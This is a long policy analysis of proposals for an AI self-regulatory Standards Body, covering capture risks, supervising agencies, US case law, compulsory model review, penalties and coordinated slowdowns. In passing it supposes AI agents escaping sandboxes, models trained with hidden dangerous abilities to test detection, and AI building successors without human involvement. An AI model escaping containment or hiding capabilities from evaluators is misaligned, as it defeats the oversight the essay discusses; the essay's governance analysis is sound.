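Nguyen and colleagues think the closest parallel is the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds, and a strict agency could lose business to a more generous one. This is evidence that testers can go easy on the clients who pay them. But a lab could not switch testers if the law recognized only one Standards Body. The parallel is closer during the voluntary stage, when a lab that disliked its results could stop submitting models.

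The usual protection is a board with an independent majority, which FINRA has. Nguyen and colleagues reply that such boards are prone to "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. One of them, Kat Duffy, said in August on a Lawfare podcast, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), that counting seats assumes public and industry members want different things, which is not always true. For example, a professor might join the board with no ties to AI and two years later run a department that depends on free computing from a lab. The long terms that protect Thomas's governors from politicians would also give this more time to happen. Requiring governors to disclose their interests every year, and to leave if they no longer met the definition of independence, would limit the problem. FINRA's record is too ambiguous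 to show how well an independent majority works.

#### Staff

The labs can also weaken a regulator by hiring its staff. Vinh Nguyen complained on the podcast that the labs ask why there are no competent outside auditors after hiring all the competent ones. He exaggerates, since groups such as METR exist. But an examiner who hopes to work for a lab next year has a reason not to annoy it, and an examiner who has just left a lab may still own shares in it.

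Banning former lab employees would shrink an already small pool of candidates. The Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The companies planning their own standards body in September seem to have drawn on the same pool. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, their working group discussed Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, as a possible scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

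Thomas would pay market salaries to full-time staff who report to the board. He expects them to become loyal to the SRO, but that is a guess. Equal pay would remove one reason to leave for a lab, though a lab can also offer shares. He would still borrow lab employees for the technical committees that draft the rules, which would keep the committees up to date but also let the labs shape each rule before the board saw it. Letting borrowed staff advise the committees without voting would be an easy precaution.

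Thomas has a more original idea for people who stay at the labs. Each lab would name "safety officers", who would form a standing committee with direct access to the board. Anyone who signed off on a required evaluation might need a license from the SRO. An officer who approved a false report could lose the license, while one who quit over a bad decision could take it to another employer. Thomas borrows the committee from NERC, the electricity regulator, so that part has a working precedent. He offers no evidence that a license would make employees more willing to defy their managers.

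To increase the supply of evaluators, Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships in return for service, stable careers, and rules on conflicts of interest. Intelligence agencies already use such scholarships to compete with private salaries. The plan seems sensible but slow, since a student who started in 2026 would not be running difficult tests for several years. On the podcast, Elham Tabassi, the third member of the group, hoped evaluation could become a profitable business. That would attract people faster, but if the labs were the customers, it would bring back the problem with credit ratings.

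#### Knowledge

Even honest, well-paid staff would need the labs to explain how their models work because, as Thomas notes, much of that knowledge is a trade secret or has never been written down. Tabassi said that an AI body would have to develop its testing methods while using them, whereas drug regulators began with an established method. She also warned that if the pass mark is public, a lab can test its model privately and submit it only once it is sure to pass.

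Hassabis's held-out tests would address that last problem, but not at first. Thomas adds that a small industry is easier to watch. The SEC's commissioners struggle to follow rule changes from many organizations, and Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members. Thomas admits that each would have far more political influence than an ordinary brokerage, and he wants strong protection for whistleblowers to offset this.

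METR's three-week trial at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can catch up quickly when a lab gives them access. But Anthropic had agreed to the trial, so it is weak evidence about a lab with something to hide. Guaranteed access would probably do more to reduce the labs' advantage than adding another expert to the board.

Thomas's broader reply is that every regulator risks capture and that the labs already influence policy through private lobbying. He expects an SRO to replace that lobbying with a formal process that includes the government and outsiders, but nothing would stop the labs from using both. He also reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with the alternatives and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. This is his best support for the SRO model as a whole, but the SEC was judging a system it supervises, in an industry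 with thousands of firms.

### Would competitors police one another?

Thomas thinks competition between labs would work against capture. Each rule costs some labs more than others, so at least one lab should always gain from its enforcement. A lab that has already spent heavily on security, for example, will want the SRO to punish a competitor that hasn't. He argues this from incentives and gives no data.

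The argument is stronger for enforcing rules than for writing them. A lab may want its competitors to obey a strict rule, but all the labs would save time and money if the rule were lenient. The labs would also deal with one another for years, so one that demanded a harsh investigation of a competitor's model could expect the same treatment when it submitted its own.

In 1994 researchers reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who were supposed to compete on price, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding them kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, regulated these dealers. Thomas cites the scandal because it led the SEC to require more varied boards, with seats reserved for the public. But it also counts against him, because it shows that competitors inside an SRO may leave one another alone when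 they all profit from the same practice. One case does not prove that AI labs would behave this way, but nobody has offered as much evidence that they would not.

### Separating the three jobs

Thomas calls the board's composition possibly "the most consequential design choice". Nguyen and colleagues disagree. On the podcast Vinh Nguyen said that the board could wait, because no arrangement of seats would matter until the money, the staff and access to models were secure. Their main proposal is to divide the work into three parts, with separate organizations and separate funding:

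- **Specifications.** One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies could pay for this work.
- **Infrastructure.** The labs would pay for shared testing tools and lend engineers to build them, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already runs AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of serving the public would test the models. The research organization RAND could contribute its experience with classified work, for example, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

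Hassabis would give nearly all of this work to the Standards Body and fund it mostly with the labs' money. Under the separated plan, a lab could still influence the design of the testing software, but it would not pay the people who decide what counts as a pass. Duffy would also keep evaluators from setting the standards they test against, because an evaluator short of time could define safety as whatever its existing tests measure.

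The plan directly addresses the funding problem, but its authors give no example of a regulator that avoided capture this way. The credit-rating crisis supports their diagnosis more than their remedy. They also don't say where the neutral funding for the specifications would come from. Thomas considers appropriations from Congress too unstable, and a foundation that held shares in AI companies would hardly be neutral. The sum could be modest, though. If 20 of the 200 engineers in the hypothetical budget wrote specifications, their pay would be $20 million a year, or 5% of the total.

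Evaluation would cost much more, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say exactly who would pay for it. If the labs did, the evaluators would again depend on the companies they judged, unless the money came through a computing charge or a long-term commitment that no lab could cancel. Three organizations would also be slower than one. When a test stopped working, the evaluators would have to persuade a second organization to change the specification and perhaps wait for the third to build new tools. It would be difficult to finish this within Hassabis's quarterly schedule.

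A cheaper compromise would keep testing and infrastructure together in the Standards Body and have only the pass mark set by people outside it. The labs could then help build the tests without paying or employing anyone who set the pass mark.

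## Which agency would supervise the body, and under what law

Once review became compulsory, a government agency would have to approve the pass mark and any other rules the labs had to follow, because under federal law a private body cannot make binding rules on its own authority. Hassabis wants the Standards Body to be "federally overseen" but does not name an agency. The choice of agency would affect who could overrule a test, who could keep a model off the market, and how much influence the president would have over both decisions.

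### What the agency would do

Thomas describes the agency's role in the most detail. The agency would approve the SRO's rules or send them back, approve its budget, hear appeals from companies, and examine the SRO itself and punish it if it neglected its duties. It would also need the power to make the SRO act, because Thomas expects that an SRO left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. For example, if AI agents kept escaping from their sandboxes and every lab wanted to put off an expensive rule on containment, the agency could order the SRO to propose a rule by a fixed date, and could write its own if the proposal was inadequate.

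A president could abuse that power by having the agency take over the drafting. Thomas would therefore limit the agency's edits to subjects Congress had assigned to the SRO, require public comment on its requests, make it explain its decisions, and let the courts settle disputes.

### The SEC, CAISI or a new agency

The SEC has supervised private regulators since the 1930s and knows how to review their rules and hear appeals from their decisions. The Treasury-backed plan that Bloomberg reported in July names the SEC, and Nguyen and colleagues think a body that reports to it could be reasonable. Thomas objects that the SEC has neither the technical expertise nor the security clearances to evaluate models for hacking or biological threats. Its lawyers could tell whether the Standards Body had followed the right procedure in adopting a biology test, but not whether the test would detect a dangerous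 model. The SEC would also need a new statute, since its power over private regulators comes from securities law.

CAISI has roughly the opposite strengths. It already tests frontier models, but it has never supervised an SRO, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is not a regulator. Its advantage in classified work is also limited. OpenAI, which wants to build on CAISI, asks the government to give CAISI access to classified computers and to national security staff and data. The Institute for Security and Technology says the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified intelligence in model evaluations do not yet exist in usable form.

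A new independent agency could hire AI experts, people with security clearances and lawyers who know self-regulatory organizations from the start. Thomas thinks it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. By then, the dangerous open models that Hassabis expects might already have arrived.

Thomas quickly dismisses the other candidates. He thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have too much political baggage, committees of several agencies are cumbersome, and the Treasury is too far from the technology. He says the Energy Department would see every question in terms of energy. He may be too hasty in rejecting that department, because it oversees the National Laboratories, and Hassabis wants those laboratories to help with testing.

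He favors splitting CAISI. Its work on pre-release evaluation and coordination between agencies would become the core of a new supervising agency inside the Commerce Department, while its work on standards, international relations and foreign models would stay at the institute. This seems the best of the options, because an agency that already employs AI testers can hire lawyers who understand SROs more easily than the SEC can hire AI testers.

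The new agency would both evaluate models and hear appeals. Hassabis wants federal agencies to help the SRO test models. If the new agency did so, a lab whose model failed would be appealing to colleagues of the people who had helped test it. A separate appeals office would reduce that problem. The agency would also belong to the department that forced Fable 5 off the market in June. Thomas replies that any agency will now follow the party in power, wherever it is placed in the government.

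### Anthropic's and OpenAI's alternatives

Anthropic and OpenAI published plans in June that would not use an SRO. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could be government employees or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

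Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, published in the week of Hassabis's essay, describes this as an agency that could block a release "immediately, from Day 1". Anthropic's white paper is more tentative. It offers lawmakers a range of enforcement options and says they could begin with a lighter version. Each developer would test its own models, publish the results, and regularly hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to check its assessment of the risks. The agency would then look for specific violations:

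- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

If the agency found a violation, it could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers could limit these powers by requiring the agency to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, or by forbidding it to act on its own view of how dangerous a model is.

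The FAA works quite differently. An aircraft maker needs the agency's certificate before a new design can carry passengers, whereas under these options a developer could often release a model first and answer to the agency afterwards. If lawmakers adopted the strictest limits, the agency could act against a dangerous model only if the developer or its evaluator had already called it dangerous, or if one of them had broken the procedure. The developer would also choose the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

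OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have Congress make CAISI a permanent institution with more money, flexible hiring and a director who reports to a cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough capacity, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine developers, including their internal use of highly capable models and their progress toward AI that improves itself.

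| | Hassabis | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The Standards Body | Congress names the risks, each developer writes its own safety framework, and an agency sets standards for evaluators | CAISI, working with developers and others |
| Who tests | The Standards Body, with federal agencies and the National Laboratories | The developer and an independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI, plus certified private assessors |
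| Who can block a release | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody outside the company |

Anthropic's plan has the best answer to who should decide, because keeping a product off the market is a serious use of state power, and an agency that does so answers to elected officials and the courts. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues on similar grounds that the government must have the final authority to set and enforce standards, and that private evaluators can never substitute for it. The weakness of Anthropic's plan is speed, since binding federal rules normally go through public notice and comment, and the plan has no effect until Congress passes it.

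The best argument for OpenAI's plan is that an institution should not get powers it cannot yet use well. A new evaluator will make mistakes, and they will do less damage if it can only give advice. Labs may also share more with an office that cannot stop their launch, and a published warning from CAISI would be embarrassing to ignore. But a lab far enough behind its competitors might ignore it anyway.

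The body Hassabis proposes could start without Congress and pay its staff enough to compete with the labs. Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire, raise money from industry and move fast, but he says it never has and that it does not let civil servants earn $1 million. OpenAI's plan points to a partial exception, the flexible hiring rules for CHIPS for America, the federal program that subsidizes chip factories. CAISI could probably use such rules to recruit faster and pay more, though not as much as the labs.

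The three plans are similar despite their different labels. All include outside testing of a small class of models, and Hassabis's compulsory stage would need a government agency behind it. They differ mainly on whether anyone outside the company could block a model's release. Altman has since called for a US-led forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Axios summarizes the idea as an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

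### Why a private body needs a government agency

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving its powers to a private party without supervising their use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind everyone else in the district. The Court objected that these producers' interests might conflict with those of their smaller competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

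Congress would repeat the mistake in *Carter* if it let five AI labs write rules that bound every startup. Requiring an agency to approve rules that the labs' organization proposed would resemble the arrangement in *Sunshine*.

The agency's approval need not be slow or thorough. The FCC uses a private nonprofit to help run a fund that subsidizes telecommunications, and relies on the nonprofit's projections to set what carriers must pay. Opponents said that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court said it was enough that the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given".

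The agency should formally approve any new test or pass mark that would decide whether a company could sell its model. For Hassabis's quarterly tests, a short review of each quarter's package would probably satisfy the courts. An agency that knew little about AI could also satisfy them by approving whatever it received, which is another reason to prefer one with technical staff.

#### Enforcement and the horse-racing cases

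Courts disagree about how closely the government must supervise a private body that enforces rules. Most of the recent cases concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Authority's power to make rules was unconstitutional because the Authority was not subordinate to the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules itself. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that change but struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* notes that the Supreme Court put the 2024 ruling on hold that October. The Supreme Court later told the lower courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

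*Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional* (Thornton, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit reached essentially the same conclusion again on June 11, 2026. The Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue people without asking the FTC, and the FTC cannot overrule its decision to bring a charge. The FTC can reverse a penalty later, but by then the penalty has usually taken effect, and the accused may have settled to avoid something worse. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same powers, reasoning that a federal judge within the FTC can review any sanction and that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before it acts. It also applied a demanding test that required the challengers to show that the law could never operate validly.

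Parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to review them, and the petitions were still pending on September 8. The Trump administration, one of those parties, is defending a private regulator's enforcement powers by asking the Court to reverse the Fifth Circuit.

FINRA suffered a narrower defeat in November 2024, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that expulsion could put a brokerage out of business before anyone in government had looked at the evidence. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA free to continue its case against the firm.

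Keeping a lab's best model off the US market could do comparable damage, so the Standards Body should not make the final decision on a failed test. The safest design would have it send its verdict to the supervising agency, which would make the binding decision. The agency should also be able to stop an investigation or a charge. Congress could write both powers into the statute to avoid depending on which appeals court is right. Hassabis's compulsory stage would then look much like Anthropic's plan, with the Standards Body as the evaluator.

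None of this restricts the voluntary stage. A lab that can walk away is not subject to government power, whoever runs the tests.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Until June 2026, anyone who wanted to protect AI testing from politics had a good reason to choose an independent commission as the supervisor, because Congress could bar the president from dismissing commissioners without a cause such as neglect of duty. On June 29, two weeks before Hassabis's essay, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the FTC. In a separate case the same day, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the FTC decision formally covers only that agency but leaves similar protections at dozens of others in doubt.

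Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another, and he relies on the SRO's private board to provide independence instead. The board's independence is now one of the better arguments for an SRO over an FAA-style agency. Under Anthropic's plan, the official who decides whether to act against a model could lose their job for defying the president's wishes, although Anthropic's proposed limits and court review would make an arbitrary decision harder to defend.

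But the protection is weaker than Thomas suggests. The nondelegation doctrine requires the agency to control the SRO's rules, so a president who could not fire the board could still order the agency to reject the board's proposals. The board could then refuse to write a bad rule, but it could not put its own proposals into force.

The board's legal position is also uncertain. In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, written for the Cato Institute, Berry (2026) argues that when Congress gives government power to a private entity, its directors must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. The president normally nominates those officers and the Senate confirms them, though Congress can let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint lower-ranking ones. If courts agreed with Berry, a body with binding powers could not use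 Thomas's elections for industry governors or his two-sided vote for independent ones. The president could probably also dismiss the board, since the majority in *Slaughter* treated making binding rules and judging cases against private parties as executive power.

Giving the government more control over the Standards Body would make it safer from a nondelegation challenge, but would also make it more like a part of the government. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad, the Supreme Court treated a nominally private corporation as governmental because Congress had created it by statute, for government purposes, and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Thomas's board would lack the last feature, because the agency could veto candidates but not choose them. Congress should probably also follow Thomas's April proposal to recognize an existing nonprofit instead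 of creating one. But some courts now look at an organization's whole relationship with the government, so neither step guarantees that the body would count as private.

Congress could make the supervising agency itself harder to misuse. *Slaughter* does not stop Congress from requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. For example, a commission could need four votes out of five to rewrite one of the Standards Body's rules. If the president dismissed the commissioners who objected, the commission would lack the votes to go ahead. The same rule could also prevent the commission from acting in an emergency, so it would suit decisions to override the Standards Body better than decisions to stop a dangerous release. CAISI has a single director, so Congress would have to turn it into a commission for this protection to apply.

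### What the president could do without Congress

The president could set up something close to Hassabis's voluntary stage by executive order. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers. The agreement would create a "proto-SRO" and shield its members from antitrust claims over their work in it. The proto-SRO would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. Thomas does not discuss how a court would respond if a competitor argued that the agreement had little to do with defense.

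The president could then use the government's purchasing power. Thomas would have agencies buy only from developers that met the approved standards. OpenAI proposes that agencies ban from government devices any frontier system that lacks a recognized safety evaluation, and refuse to buy products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. These conditions would matter to American labs with large federal contracts, but would have little effect on Moonshot or on a lab that could make more from an early launch than from the government.

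The events of June showed that the executive branch can also pull a model from the market under existing export-control law. An administration could, in principle, threaten to do so whenever a lab skipped or failed the Standards Body's review. Such a threat would make the voluntary stage compulsory in practice, but through the opaque process that Conner criticizes.

Thomas says the rest requires legislation. Only Congress could require every frontier developer to join the SRO, make its rules binding on them, and turn CAISI into an agency with the legal power to supervise the SRO. A later president could cancel an executive order on taking office but would need Congress to repeal a statute. Hassabis writes that a compulsory stage "could quickly follow" once the tests had been shown to work, but whether it does depends more on Congress than on the tests.

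### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law creating such a body, and it was not close to doing so when Hassabis published his essay. The most prominent legislative text at the time was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in early June as a discussion draft, a step before a formal bill. It preceded both Google's white paper and Hassabis's essay. Thomas's July survey of the FINRA-style plans mentions no bill and describes the idea as under consideration inside the executive branch. ARI reported that summer that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation within weeks.

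Any such bill would also have to deal with state law, which Hassabis does not mention. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that address the same risks, so that developers face one set of rules. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal system were at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the functions the federal law took over. ARI takes nearly the same position.

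The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress can cancel state laws with one sentence in a bill, but the federal tests meant to replace them may take years to develop, and developers could face neither in the meantime. Hassabis's plan is especially exposed to this risk because it begins with a voluntary stage of unknown length. A bill based on it could keep the state laws in force until the supervising agency approves the first binding tests.

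## Compulsory review, penalties and a coordinated slowdown

A statute could make the Standards Body's tests binding, but someone would still have to decide when the tests were good enough to be compulsory and what should happen to a lab that failed one. Hassabis would make review compulsory once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would judge that, how, or by when.

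### When review would become compulsory

On a natural reading, a protocol is effective if it catches dangerous models without failing many safe ones. It is robust if repeating it gives the same result and labs cannot easily train their models to beat it. The Standards Body could measure both, though this would be expensive. Researchers could train some models to have hidden dangerous abilities, mix them with harmless ones, and count how many the testers caught. If the testers caught all 20 of 20 dangerous models, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 86%, because a protocol with that rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A second team could repeat some reviews to see how often the two teams disagreed.

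The Standards Body would be a poor judge of the results because its staff would be evaluating their own work, and its industry governors could keep asking for more evidence if they preferred the voluntary stage. The supervising agency has less at stake, so Congress could set the measure in law and leave the agency to apply it.

Yoshua Bengio mainly criticized the plan for lacking this kind of detail. According to Kahn, he said he understood the pragmatic argument for starting voluntarily, but "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent audits, which would matter more in the compulsory stage because a lab would then have a reason to submit a safer version of its model than the one it planned to sell. Auditors could catch this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights the Standards Body tested with one from the model in use.

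The pragmatic argument for a voluntary process is mostly political. Kahn notes that the Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want a licensing regime, so a voluntary, lab-funded process at arm's length from the government may be the most likely to win the president's approval. A voluntary stage also needs no statute, and it lets a new organization make its early mistakes while those mistakes do the labs less harm.

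Under voluntary review, the labs most willing to submit their models are probably the ones least likely to cheat. Two years of smooth cooperation with them would therefore be poor evidence that the tests could catch a lab that was trying to hide something. A voluntary system that seems to be working also reduces the pressure to replace it.

A roadmap could set a date on which review becomes compulsory unless the agency publishes its reasons for a delay. January 2028 would be an obvious choice, since that is roughly when Hassabis expects uncontrollable open models to have dangerous abilities. The agency would need the option to postpone because the law might otherwise enforce bad tests. Congress has made little progress on AI legislation, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control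 of both chambers in January.

### What would happen after a failed review

Suppose a lab submits a model on March 2 and plans to release it on April 1. Suppose also that a model fails if, with its safety filters off, it completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than three of ten attempts. On March 20 the testers report that it succeeded in six.

During the voluntary stage, the lab could release the model on April 1 anyway. Hassabis proposes no penalty for this and does not say whether the Standards Body would publish the result. During the compulsory stage, the lab could not deploy the model in the United States, though it could presumably sell it abroad and keep using it internally. Hassabis does not say whether the lab could fix the model and resubmit it, whether a second review would take another 30 days, or whether a better filter could resolve a failure that the testers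 had measured with the filters off. He also does not say who would hear a complaint that the test was faulty, or what the penalty would be for releasing the model anyway.

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of all the proposals for an AI SRO. He would have it focus mainly on finding and fixing problems. Enforcement staff would be separate from the people who design the tests, and would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. If they found a possible violation and the developer disputed it, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy.

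In the example, the lab might add a filter that blocks requests for network attacks and agree to watch for accounts that try to get around it. The testers would then run the hacking tests again with the filter on. If the model now succeeded in one attempt out of ten, it could go on sale in mid-April, perhaps with some extra testing later. Most labs would probably accept this, since a two-week delay would harm them less than a long dispute.

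But the lab might insist that the test was wrong, for instance because the testers gave the model specialized hacking tools that no ordinary customer would have. Thomas reserves formal adjudication for the rare disputes, like this one, that the two sides don't settle. The lab could appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court.

Thomas would let the SRO impose only lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or stricter monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervising agency would handle major violations, and it alone would normally suspend a model already in use or impose a large fine. It could also act directly against a lab if the SRO did not. In his April article, Thomas had proposed letting the SRO itself suspend models and fine companies. The July version is legally safer because some courts have become skeptical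 of private bodies that punish people.

Thomas sets no deadlines for these steps and does not say what happens to the model during an appeal. If the lab has to withhold the model, it could win the appeal after a newer model has made the old one obsolete. FINRA took more than four months to reach just a first-level decision in the Spartan case. If the lab can sell the model while it appeals, any lab could get around the review by appealing. One compromise would be to allow a limited release to vetted partners during the appeal, as the government did with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and to require a first decision within 30 days.

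Appeals to the board would also create a conflict of interest, because some governors would work for the lab's competitors. Those competitors might gain millions of customers if the board kept the model off the market. Only the independent governors should hear such appeals.

Fines would have to be far larger than FINRA's to deter labs. If a new model earned $20 million a day, a lab that skipped a 30-day review would gain $600 million. All the fines FINRA imposed in 2025 would amount to less than four days of that income. Nobody could skip a review unnoticed, but a lab might get away with secretly submitting a weakened version of its model. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make the attempt unprofitable. Suspension is probably the better deterrent because it stops the income.

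Dario Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports that power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. If he is right, appeals may be more common than Thomas hopes.

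### What a slowdown would slow

The most far-reaching power in the essay would apply to the whole industry instead of one model. Hassabis writes that his framework could be "ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide this, on what evidence, or how long a slowdown would last.

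The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* describes the proposed body's ability to coordinate a slowdown as a power "to hit pause". That is too strong, because coordinating a slowdown doesn't mean ordering one, and a lab could presumably refuse to take part. The article also expresses doubt that a body dependent on the labs for funding would ever tell them to stop.

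There is still a good reason to put the idea in the charter early. OpenAI has said that AI may someday speed up its own development so much that the world will need to control its pace. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that if nobody lays the groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

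A slowdown could apply to the release of new models, their training, or their use inside the labs. Delaying releases would be the simplest option but would do the least to slow development, because the labs could keep using the models internally.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tried slowing training on a small scale. On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. According to ABC News'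 *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, added the delay to its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

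Both could be right, since Amodei was describing a commercial race and the forecasters were estimating when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic is delaying one training run, but its researchers are still looking for better methods with help from existing models. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found by then.

Amodei also wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He proposes requiring a lab that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it internally to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effect of such waits. The table gives both sets of results.

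| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks later. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence: 37 days later |
| Longer wait for every new model | For 60–90 days, full automation of AI research: about 2 months later. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months later | For 60 days, superintelligence: 126 days later |

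The two sets of results are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland calls his figures for the longer wait highly uncertain, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The comparison between measures is more useful than the exact numbers. In this model, restricting what labs do with their best AI slows progress much more than postponing a training run. But a lab under such restrictions can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse, so Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September.

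Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, finds Anthropic's 14 days almost absurd. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the company to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. But Lifland considers even 14 days worthwhile, partly as practice for longer waits.

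#### From one lab to all of them

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading lab can slow one part of its work without a Standards Body, an agreement or permission from anyone. The immediate financial cost also seems to have been small. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is weak evidence.

Anthropic's six-week delay does not show that other labs would do the same, that anyone could make them, or how much a joint delay would achieve. If the effect is small mainly because research continues during the six weeks, five labs that all postponed a training run but continued their research might not gain much more time than Anthropic did alone. A joint slowdown would probably have to restrict research too, for example by capping the computing power each lab can use for it, which is the measure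 Lifland prefers.

The estimate of two to three days covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. The six-week delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal.

### Checking compliance, and why a lab might cheat

Anyone can see whether a lab has released a model. Training is harder to check from outside, and internal use is harder still. A large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector with access to a data center's records could probably spot one, although the lab might describe it as several smaller experiments. To check that a lab was observing a waiting period before internal use, the inspector would need to know which model every researcher and automated agent was using, and for what.

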